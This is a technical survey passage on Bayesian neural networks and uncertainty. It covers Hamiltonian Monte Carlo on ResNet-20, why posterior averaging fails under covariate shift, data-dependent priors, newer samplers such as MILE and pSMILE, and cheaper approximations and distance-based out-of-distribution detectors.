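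A related dispute concerns uncertainty about the weights themselves, which can remain even when the network's function is fully known. For example, if we double the weights going into a ReLU unit and halve those coming out, the network computes the same function, so the two settings fit any data equally well. Young describes David Rügamer's *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) as a study of this case. This kind of uncertainty doesn't affect predictions, so it gives a system no reason to abstain.

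### Unknown to which hypotheses?

Rocha and colleagues argue that a question is open only relative to a class of hypotheses. Their main example is the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$. They trained models on 1,200 points whose distance from the origin was between 1 and 2.2, and tested them at distances up to 4. A search over simple formulas recovered the function exactly. The function repeats whenever $x^2+y^2$ increases by $2\pi$, and for 56.3% of the distant test points, subtracting one or more periods from $x^2+y^2$ gives a value within the range of the training data. Anyone who knows the period can therefore use the training data to find the answers at those points.

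An ensemble of six neural networks was badly wrong on both these points and the others, and the disagreement among the networks was less than a quarter of the ensemble's actual error. The networks disagreed more on the points that periodicity settles, which were on average farther from the training data. When used to detect unanswerable questions, disagreement and distance therefore both tended to flag the answerable ones instead, with scores of 0.67 and 0.69 in the wrong direction.

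Rocha and colleagues call it a false abstention when a distance-based detector rejects points whose answers follow from periodicity. This label is correct only for a system that has the formula. The ensemble answered those points incorrectly, so it should have abstained. The 56.3% figure also depends on which hypotheses are assumed, because it counts only what follows from periodicity. Someone who trusts the complete formula can answer every test point.

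They conclude that only a system committed to an exact hypothesis has a reliable internal sign of its own success. Their evidence comes from a search for a formula to fit a synthetic function, using a vocabulary that included the sine. When they removed the sine, the best remaining formulas fitted the training data much worse. This revealed the failure, but the difference would be harder to detect in noisy data. Their test for a clear winner is close to a Bayesian one, since a formula must lead by enough to hold at least half the posterior probability under a uniform prior. The argument therefore counts against particular hypothesis classes and the estimates built on them, not against Bayesian reasoning over a better class.

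Another of their experiments shows that an ensemble's disagreement can be much smaller than its error when every hypothesis in the class has the same defect. They trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on a function that falls with the square of distance and tested it at new distances. The networks' disagreement was only 9% of their error, because all of them continued in a straight line in the same direction.

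### The limits of proof

A guarantee that a model will detect unfamiliar inputs requires a definition of "unfamiliar", and D'Angelo and Henning explain why there is no agreed definition. If everything outside the set of natural images counted as unfamiliar, ordinary photographs with slight noise would too. A threshold on probability density can accept inputs from regions where real data never occur. The typical set, a more careful notion from information theory, avoids that problem but requires judging groups of inputs instead of single ones.

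The ReLU theorems avoid the difficulty by using distance, which limits how well they apply to images. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to bounded inputs, such as pixel values, which have a minimum and a maximum. Multiplying a photograph's pixels by 2,000 takes them outside the range any camera could record. A photograph of a giraffe lies in the same bounded space as the photographs of cats and dogs, and may be closer to some of the dog photographs than those are to each other. A limit at infinity does not determine the model's confidence on it. Adversarial examples usually lie even closer to the training data and need a different kind of proof.

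No theorem of this type can prove that the prior contains a good description of the world. D'Angelo and Henning assume that it does, and in some of their examples the posterior uncertainty still doesn't identify unfamiliar inputs. When the assumption is false, the formulas still give exact variances, but these measure disagreement among hypotheses that may all be wrong.

D'Angelo and Henning suggest searching for the inputs on which a model is most certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. This check needs no list of unfamiliar inputs. They tried it with an infinitely wide ReLU network on flat slices through the space of digit images, and the points of lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

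## Exact inference, its cost and its results

With four hypotheses, as in the giraffe example, the predictive average takes a few multiplications. A neural network has far more hypotheses, because every combination of values for its weights is a separate one. ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 20 layers, has about 270,000 weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of combinations would have more than 81,000 digits.

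Drawing random hypotheses from the prior doesn't help, because almost none fit the data. Suppose a useless classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 on each of 40,960 training pictures, and a good one gives it 0.9. The good classifier's likelihood is larger by a factor of $9^{40{,}960}$, or about $10^{39{,}000}$. Nearly all of the average therefore comes from regions that random draws would never reach in practice. A usable method has to find those regions and sample them in proportion to posterior probability.

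### What the hardness proofs cover

Complexity theory has a formal version of this difficulty for *Bayesian networks*, which are distinct from Bayesian neural networks and need not involve a neural network. A Bayesian network, or belief network, is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, in which the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables that point to it. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

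One of those problems is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. A formula with 50 true-or-false variables can be turned into a Bayesian network with a fair coin for each variable and a node for each logical operation. The probability that the formula is true is the number of assignments that satisfy it, divided by $2^{50}$. Computing this probability exactly therefore shows whether any assignment satisfies the formula.

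Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard. This holds when the error only has to be below 0.5, a bound that always answering 0.5 just misses, since its error can be exactly 0.5. A rough estimate of the probability that the formula is true could not distinguish one chance in $2^{50}$ from zero, but rough conditional estimates are enough to find a satisfying assignment. Suppose an algorithm could estimate, with error below 0.5, the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable true, and we can fix it at true. Otherwise some satisfying assignment makes it false, and we fix it at false. Repeating this for all 50 variables produces a satisfying assignment if there is one. Learning poses the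 same kind of problem, because a posterior is conditional on the training labels, and any particular set of labels was very improbable in advance.

Both results concern the worst case. On the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, they rule out a fast method that works on every Bayesian network, but a particular network may still be easy. If the diagram is a tree, for example, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to its size. Ordinary training is also hard in theory. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that deciding whether any weights fit the data is NP-complete even for a network of three units, yet engineers train enormous networks. The hardness proofs are a good reason not to expect a guarantee that covers every model, but they are weak evidence that the posterior of any particular neural network is hard to compute.

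### The bill for a Gaussian process

Gaussian process regression avoids the integral because its posterior has an exact formula. The formula takes a lot of memory and computation because it contains the matrix $K+\sigma^2 I$, which has a row and a column for every training example. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 GB at eight bytes each. The standard method, Cholesky factorisation, needs about $n^3/3$ operations for $n$ examples, or about $4\times10^{13}$ here.

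A processor that performs $10^{13}$ operations a second would finish the calculation in about four seconds, so it is practical at this size. Ten times the data would need a hundred times the memory, or 2 TB, and a thousand times the operations, which would take the same processor over an hour. With five million examples, the matrix would fill 200 TB and the calculation would take 48 days.

Classification is also difficult because the formula assumes that each observation is a number with Gaussian noise, and a label such as "dog" is not a number. A Gaussian process classifier must either approximate the posterior or treat its labels as if they were numbers.

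### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo step by step

For a finite neural network, the closest practical method to exact inference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It requires only the function

$$f(w)=\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)+\log p(w)$$

and its gradient. The denominator in Bayes' rule drops out because the method only compares one set of weights with another.

The idea, which comes from physics, is to treat $w$ as the position of a particle sliding without friction over a landscape whose height at $w$ is $-f(w)$, so that the valleys are the probable sets of weights. One iteration has three parts.

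1. Draw a random momentum $m$, with an independent standard Gaussian value for each weight.
2. Follow the particle for a fixed time $\tau$ in small steps of size $\Delta$. Each *leapfrog* step updates the momentum by half a step, moves the weights by a full step and updates the momentum by another half step:

$$m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta m,\qquad m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$$

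3. Accept the end point $w'$, where the momentum is $m'$, with probability

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\big(f(w')-f(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert m'\rVert^2\big)\Big\}.$$

If the end point is rejected, the old weights count as a sample again.

A real particle would keep its total energy, $-f(w)+\frac12\lVert m\rVert^2$, constant, and every end point would be accepted. The simulation makes small errors, which the third part corrects for. For example, a single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior has $\nabla f(w)=-w$. If it starts at $w=1$ with $m=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.2$, the first half step lowers the momentum to 0.4, the weight moves to 1.08, and the second half step lowers the momentum to 0.292. The energy rises from 0.6250 to 0.6258, so the acceptance probability is 99.9%. Larger steps reduce computation but cause larger errors and more rejections.

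The path length also matters, because a short path ends near its starting point and adds little information. If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, the particle would oscillate with a period of $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its random initial momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. This suggests a path length of $\tau=\pi\alpha/2$.

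### Sixty million epochs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied this method to ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They based the path length on the prior because they expected the prior to determine the scale of the posterior for most weights, which measurements later confirmed. The prior variance was 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.447 and a path length of 0.70248. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps. The small step was necessary because, in short trial runs, the average acceptance probability was 72% with it and 12.5% with a step fifty times as large.

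Every leapfrog step needs the gradient over the whole training set, so it takes about as much computation as one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary training. The researchers ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each, which left 720. The three chains together took the equivalent of just over 61 million epochs. Ordinary training of the same network took 500 epochs, so the same computation would have trained it about 120,000 times. The chains ran on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and each sample took roughly an hour, or about twelve days per chain.

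To make the posterior well defined, the researchers replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one picture depend on the others processed with it, with a version that treats each picture separately. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function to improve the acceptance rate. They did not use data augmentation (training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each picture) because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. They kept only 40,960 of the 50,000 training pictures so that each chip would hold exactly 80.

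HMC draws from the true posterior only if it runs long enough, and no test can prove that it has, because an undiscovered region may always hold most of the probability. Izmailov and colleagues compared the spread of predictions within each chain to the spread across chains. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the two were close enough to pass a common convergence threshold. Some of the weights failed it badly, which matters less because many sets of weights compute nearly the same function. One chain and the average of the other two gave the same top label to 94% of the test images. The samples are therefore a good but imperfect reference for the exact posterior.

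### Better on familiar pictures

On the ordinary test set, HMC classified 89.6% of pictures correctly, against 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single network. It also gave the correct labels higher probabilities than the ensemble did. HMC led on both measures on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and on a set of film reviews. Individual samples were often overconfident, and on some pictures the probability of the correct label swung between almost 0 and almost 1 from one sample to the next. Their average was well calibrated because their errors differed.

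These results contradicted a 2020 report by Wenzel and colleagues that Bayesian networks did worse than ordinarily trained networks unless one sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power $1/T$, with a "temperature" $T$ below 1. Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier code and traced most of the effect to data augmentation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation and batch normalisation, but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without augmentation.

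The same figures limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the comparison with ensembles. HMC outperformed ensembles when data augmentation was excluded, but ordinary training normally uses augmentation and benefits from it. Sampling the sharpened posterior with augmentation, using a method that needs much less compute, gave higher accuracy than HMC without augmentation.

To test detection, the researchers scored each input by the probability of its most likely class. This probability came from the predictive average, so the score did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They compared HMC with deep ensembles and two specialised detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN rescales a network's scores and slightly alters the input. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training classes. SVHN is a set of photographed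 house numbers.

| AUROC of a CIFAR-10 model on | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

On CIFAR-100, HMC ranked four more pairs of pictures correctly per thousand than the ensemble did, but used more than two thousand times the computation. Pictures of house numbers look much less like the training pictures and should be easier to detect, but HMC detected them only slightly better than it detected CIFAR-100 pictures, while the Mahalanobis detector became almost perfect. The posterior depends on the particular network and prior, and the network's architecture largely determines where the hypotheses disagree. Approximating that posterior more closely cannot add disagreement that the exact posterior lacks.

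### Worse on corrupted pictures

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test pictures with noise, blur, fog or similar damage added at five levels of intensity. The objects remain the same, so this is covariate shift. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy on the clean and corrupted pictures, and how often each method that needs less computation than HMC gave the same top label as HMC.

Four of the methods that use less computation are samplers that compute gradients from small random batches of data and skip the accept-or-reject test. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to ordinary training steps. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds momentum, and its cyclical version repeatedly raises and lowers the step size. A further version also rescales the step for groups of weights. Another method, mean-field variational inference, fits an independent Gaussian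 to each weight.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, clean | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
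| SGHMC | 89.4% | 78.2% | 92.0% | 79.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| Cyclical SGHMC with rescaling | 87.5% | 73.4% | 91.0% | 79.7% |

On the corrupted images, HMC lost nearly 19 percentage points of accuracy and ordinary training lost 12, which left the two about equal on average. At high corruption intensities, HMC was less accurate than a single ordinary network. Every other method in the table did better than both on these images.

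Cyclical SGHMC came closest to HMC on both sets of pictures. Deep ensembles, which many researchers consider non-Bayesian, came about as close as SGLD and clearly closer than mean-field variational inference. Among the four samplers, the two closest to HMC on corrupted pictures were also the two least accurate, and Izmailov and colleagues suggest that success on such pictures may indicate a poor approximation to the posterior. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because any method that agreed perfectly with HMC would share its 29% error rate. Ordinary training does not fit the pattern, since it was the furthest from HMC and no more accurate.

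A smaller experiment with handwritten digits isolated the effect. All methods were about equally accurate on clean digits. After the researchers added strong noise, a network trained in the ordinary way still classified nearly 60% correctly, while a single HMC sample classified about 20% correctly. Averaging many samples recovered only part of the difference, but sampling at a temperature of 0.001, which keeps the weights close to the best-fitting ones, eliminated it.

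### Weights that no training picture tested

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) identifies a cause of poor performance under covariate shift. It compares HMC with the MAP solution, the single set of weights with the highest posterior density, which ordinary regularised training approximates. In the MNIST digits, some pixels near the border are black in every training image. Their value is zero, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on any training prediction. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior.

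The MAP solution sets such a weight to zero, the peak of a Gaussian prior, while a posterior sample gives it a random value. The difference has no effect until a test image contains light in that corner. The MAP solution then multiplies that light by zero, while the Bayesian network multiplies it by a random number.

Suppose 100 pixels were black throughout training and then all light up to intensity 1, and the prior variance is 0.2, as in the ResNet experiment. Each pixel adds a random amount with variance 0.2 to the input of a first-layer neuron. Together they add a variance of $100\times1^2\times0.2=20$, or a standard deviation of about 4.5. The study's digit networks had a prior variance of 0.01, so the added variance would be 1.

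Averaging over samples does not cancel this noise. The random amounts average to zero, but a ReLU unit outputs 0 for negative inputs and passes on positive ones. If the unit's input would otherwise have been 0, noise with a standard deviation of 4.5 raises its average output from 0 to about 1.8, and later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

Constant pixels are the simplest case. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every training image. The data then determine the sum of their two weights but not the difference, so the difference keeps its prior distribution and affects the output whenever corruption makes the pixels unequal. The study proves this for any linear relationship that holds throughout the training data. In a convolutional network, the first layer applies the same small filter to every patch of the picture, so a corner that is always black is harmless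 in itself. The relationships that matter are those among the pixels within a patch.

With ResNet-20, a convolutional network, HMC was more than five points more accurate than the MAP solution on clean images. But on the most heavily pixelated images, HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the MAP solution.

The explanation also predicts which disturbances should do harm. When the researchers added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, HMC lost much more accuracy than the MAP solution. Along the 50 directions in which they varied most, the two were similarly robust. Shifting a digit sideways preserves the relationships within patches, and convolutional Bayesian networks handled it well. Very small training sets should also cause trouble, because they leave many directions untested. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53% accurate and the MAP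 solution 66%, but with 1,000, both were 90% accurate.

The same analysis explains why methods that use less compute can be more robust. A deep ensemble averages several MAP-like solutions, each with small weights in the untested directions. Mean-field variational inference treats all weights as independent, so it cannot represent a posterior in which the sum of two weights is known but their difference is not. Its accuracy on digits with Gaussian noise was 62.5%, compared with 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for the MAP solution.

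### Is the extra doubt justified?

A defender of exact inference could reply that the posterior should be uncertain, because the training data contain no information about what light in the corner means. The hypotheses should therefore make different predictions, and the system can abstain. This holds for Bayesian linear regression with a prior centred on zero, where unfamiliar light in the corner leaves the average prediction unchanged and only increases the variance. In a network with nonlinear units, the average prediction changes as well.

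Izmailov and colleagues answer that a model with a good representation of uncertainty should not be very uncertain about a picture that is still easy to recognise. Their measurements give mixed evidence on whether the model's uncertainty is at least correct. With a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, HMC had a better log-likelihood and calibration error than the MAP solution on average, so its lower confidence partly made up for its lower accuracy. It was worse than MAP on both measures under the most severe pixelation and impulse noise, and much worse than a deep ensemble under severe corruption in general. With ResNet-20, HMC's log-likelihood was also slightly below that of ordinary training at the highest corruption intensity. A system that used these probabilities to decide when to abstain would probably have done better with the ensemble.

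The Bayesian network did outperform an ordinarily trained one under one kind of shift. The training digits included ten added pixels that revealed the correct class, and the researchers removed these pixels for the test. A convolutional network trained in the ordinary way was 49% accurate, HMC was 64% accurate and a deep ensemble was 73% accurate. The misleading pixels varied during training, so the data did constrain their weights, and averaging reduced the dependence on them.

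### Priors that follow the data

Since the untested weights keep their prior values, one remedy is to choose a prior that keeps them small. The *EmpCov* prior replaces the usual Gaussian on the first layer with

$$p(w^{1})=\mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ is a scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s$, the weights have a prior variance of $\alpha s+\epsilon$. In a direction where the inputs never vary, only $\epsilon$ remains. If $\epsilon$ were 0.0001, the hundred pixels in the earlier calculation would add a variance of 0.01 instead of 20. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, and Izmailov and colleagues argue that this makes it a legitimate prior.

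It helped substantially with a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it made HMC competitive with deep ensembles. The largest gains were on noise and on related data sets, such as house numbers for a model trained on handwritten digits. With a convolutional network on digits, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33% to 58%, but it did not help significantly with brightness or fog.

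Those two corruptions make the whole picture lighter. If every pixel increases by $c$, the output of a filter changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights, so a filter whose weights sum to zero is unaffected. The *SumFilter* prior therefore favours sums near zero. With this prior, HMC matched or outperformed the MAP solution on all but two of the digit corruptions, but the prior did not help with Gaussian noise. With the EmpCov prior, HMC was still less accurate than the MAP solution on CIFAR-10 pictures with altered contrast, and the prior gave no benefit on the test with ten misleading pixels.

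More conventional changes helped even less. Laplace and Student-t priors, which allow more large weights than a Gaussian does, didn't remove the problem. Low temperatures helped mainly with noise.

EmpCov encodes the assumption that anything constant during training is irrelevant. This is sensible for stray light in the corner of a digit image. But if a new camera used a corner pixel to signal a fault, none of the hypotheses' predictions would depend on that pixel, so they would not show the disagreement that might have warned the user. The periodic kernel discussed earlier carries the same risk.

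### Faster samplers since 2025

HMC at the scale of 2021 was a research instrument, and its users did not recommend it for practical work. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, introduced a much cheaper sampler called MILE. It first trains several networks in the ordinary way and then starts a chain from each, so no chain wastes time looking for a good region. Within a chain, the weights $w$ move at constant speed in a direction $u$:

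$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^{\top})\left(\frac{\nabla\log p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dB\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $dB$ is random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. The factor $I-uu^{\top}$ removes any push along the direction of travel, so the gradient can turn the particle but not change its speed. In HMC, the particle accelerates downhill.

MILE also drops the accept-or-reject test. Energy error grows with the number of weights, so a method that keeps the test must take smaller steps in larger networks. Dropping it introduces a small bias, and MILE adjusts the step size to limit the energy error. A chain takes 60,000 steps with two gradients each, or 120,000 gradient evaluations. The earlier method of the same kind, built on the No-U-Turn Sampler (a self-tuning version of HMC), needed about 1.1 million, and one chain in the ResNet-20 experiment needed 20 million.

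In scaling tests, MILE was seven to nine times as fast as the earlier method. On a large protein regression data set, training the ensemble took 12 minutes, and sampling added 20 minutes with MILE or 153 minutes with the No-U-Turn Sampler. On the smallest data set, MILE was no faster. Sommer and colleagues estimate that MILE needs about twice as much computation in total as a deep ensemble, but in their timings for the six regression data sets, it took about two to five times as long, including training.

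The largest network in these tests, with 106,190 weights, classified film reviews with 78.8% accuracy, against 78.6% for the deep ensemble. The gain was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where a network of 61,706 weights reached 92.5% against 91.8%. MILE still uses the whole training set to compute each gradient, which rules out very large data sets.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted the method to small random batches, which give noisy estimates of the gradient. They proved that this noise is harmless in the limit of tiny steps if it is equally strong in every direction. Real batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which moves the samples away from the posterior. Their sampler, pSMILE, reduces this error by rescaling each weight according to the noise in its gradient.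 In a ten-dimensional test with a known answer, rescaling lowered the bias from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.0001 for the version with exact gradients.

In a larger network, with 428,000 weights, the simple versions diverged even with rescaling. The researchers added a check that undoes any step whose energy error is unusually large compared with recent ones, and adjusts the step size as the chain runs. This check takes less computation than HMC's test, but it does not guarantee samples from the true posterior.

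With these changes, the sampler ran on networks of up to 22 million weights. The table compares its main results with those of a deep ensemble. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten classes, and the vision transformer is built from the same kind of layers as a language model. The last two columns give the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, which is roughly the average error rate over all possible thresholds for abstaining.

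| Network and data | Weights | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, pSMILE | Risk–coverage area, ensemble | Risk–coverage area, pSMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 90.0% | 91.4% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | 76.9% | 77.3% | 0.065 | 0.059 |

The sampler therefore improves abstention on familiar pictures as well as accuracy, though its risk is lower partly because it makes fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, an older cyclical form of SGLD did equally well, with 91.4% accuracy and an area of 0.011. All the CIFAR-10 accuracies are below the roughly 95% that a single ResNet-18 commonly reaches with a full training recipe, so they are useful for comparing methods under the same conditions but do not show the best accuracy available. The clearest practical advantage of pSMILE over SGHMC, another established sampler, was in a small language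 model with 10.8 million weights. There, pSMILE improved on the ensemble at every initial step size tested, while SGHMC failed badly at some.

Faster sampling does not change the posterior, so even if a new sampler reproduced it faithfully, the weights that no training image constrains would still take random values from the prior. MILE and pSMILE start from trained networks, where those weights are usually small, so their robustness to corrupted images may depend on how far the chains move from their starting points.

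## Cheaper approximations and how they fare on unfamiliar data

Sampling the posterior of a network with 270,000 weights took the equivalent of 61 million epochs. For larger networks, researchers usually replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, most often a Gaussian centred on one good set of weights. Even a Gaussian is too big to store in full, because its covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with 7 billion weights, that is about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of them need storing, but at two bytes each they would still take up 49 exabytes, while the weights themselves take up 14 gigabytes. Every practical method discards nearly all of this matrix, but they differ in which part they keep.

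### What each approximation keeps and loses

*Mean-field variational inference* gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

where $q$ is the approximation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far it is from the prior. The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior where the data give no reason to move. Maximising the difference also brings $q$ as close as possible, by the same measure, to the true posterior. The standard version, Bayes by Backprop, does this by gradient descent. It doubles the number of parameters, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, because every weight needs a mean and a variance.

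Treating weights as independent can make the mean-field approximation understate uncertainty. In the earlier example, two pixels are equal in every training picture, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data determine the sum with an error variance of 0.01. The exact posterior gives each weight a variance of 0.50, because one can rise while the other falls. The best pair of independent Gaussians has a variance of only 0.0099 each, since wider ones would cover many sums that the data rule out. If a test picture lights up only one pixel, uncertainty about its weight adds noise to the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.71 under the exact posterior and 0.10 under the mean-field approximation.

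The IVON optimiser (Improved Variational Online Newton) learns the same kind of independent Gaussians but updates them using estimates of the loss function's curvature. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports that IVON matches the accuracy of AdamW, a standard optimiser for large networks, with nearly the same training compute. IVON therefore removes most of the extra training compute of variational inference, but it loses the same correlations.

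Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's units to zero at every step. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps dropout on after training, runs each input through the network several times with different units dropped, and averages the predictions. It requires no extra computation during training. However, the spread of the predictions depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the designer usually fixes in advance. If a unit adds 2 to a score and drops out 10% of the time, its contribution has a variance of $0.1\times0.9\times2^2=0.36$. This variance is the same whether the network learned that value from a hundred examples or a million, whereas a posterior would narrow with the additional data.

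The *Laplace approximation* starts from a network that someone has already trained. At the MAP solution $w^*$ the log posterior has no slope, so near that point a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\approx\text{const}-\tfrac12(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. This is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. For a single weight with a curvature of 25, the standard deviation is 0.2. The approximation describes one peak of the posterior and assumes that it has a Gaussian shape.

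$H$ is too big to store for a large network, so several approximations reduce it. A diagonal approximation keeps only the curvature for each individual weight. A low-rank one keeps the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply and gives all the others their prior variance. A last-layer approximation treats everything before the final layer as fixed. In a ten-class ResNet-18, the final layer has about 5,000 weights, and their covariance matrix has 26 million entries, which fit in a laptop's memory. However, this approximation ignores all uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers compute nothing that separates a giraffe from a dog, a distribution over the last layer's weights can't separate them either.

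In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) compared these versions on noisy samples of a sine wave. After they tuned the prior and the noise level to minimise the negative log-likelihood, the last-layer version scored 0.45, the low-rank one 0.50, the full matrix 0.51 and the diagonal 2.58. When they chose only the prior, by a different criterion, the diagonal version did best with 0.77 and the last-layer version did worst with 1.53. They meant the example to demonstrate software, not to rank methods, but it shows how much the results depend on tuning.

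*Deep ensembles* represent the posterior by five to ten separately trained networks, which cover several of its peaks but do not capture the width of each. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) also trained several Gaussian approximations separately and averaged them. One of these, SWAG, fits a low-rank Gaussian to copies of the weights saved at intervals during ordinary training.

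The table compares the costs for a network of 7 billion weights.

| Method | Numbers to store | Training | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gaussian | 5 × 10¹⁹ | not feasible | – |
| Mean-field or IVON | 14 billion | IVON: close to ordinary | several |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7 billion | ordinary | several |
| Low-rank Laplace, 100 directions | 707 billion | ordinary, then curvature | several, or one linearised |
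| Deep ensemble of five | 35 billion | five times ordinary | five |

### Detectors that measure distance or density

Recognising an unfamiliar input does not require a posterior. An ordinary network turns each picture into a list of features before it classifies it, and a detector can check how far those features lie from the ones seen in training. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, describe two common ways to do this. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to each class and measures the distance

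$$d(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance for class $c$. A deviation of 1 counts as ten units in a direction where the class has a standard deviation of 0.1, but as half a unit where it has a standard deviation of 2. The nearest-neighbour detector instead averages the distances to the $k$ closest stored examples. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it has to keep those examples in memory.

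Both need only one pass through the network, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate several single-pass distance methods among the best detectors. Their weakness is that they rely on the classifier's features. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that classifiers tend to discard information that doesn't help separate the training classes, though that information may be what distinguishes an unfamiliar input. A network that tells cats from dogs by their ears may compute little else, in which case its features would group a giraffe with upright ears with the cats.

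A system also has to combine the distance with the classifier's probabilities. The usual method is to set a threshold that 5% of familiar inputs exceed, then abstain on inputs above it and classify the rest. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that this rejects some inputs that are easy to classify, and that it treats an input just below the threshold as if it were certainly familiar. They relabel the most distant 5% of a held-out set as an extra class and fit a function that turns distance into a score for that class. A single softmax then converts this score and the other class scores into probabilities. In their tests on variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this did better than the fixed threshold.

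*Density models* estimate how common an input is. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, build on a 2020 method that converts the density of an input's features under each class into a virtual number of training examples, $n_j$, and predicts class $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1+n_j}{\sum_l(1+n_l)}.$$

In evidential deep learning, the network outputs a virtual count for each class, and one is added to each count before the prediction is calculated. Counts of 98 for dog and 0 for cat therefore give a prediction of 99% dog. For a strange input, both counts are close to zero and the prediction is close to 50%. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the results are highly sensitive to design choices and that the epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data.

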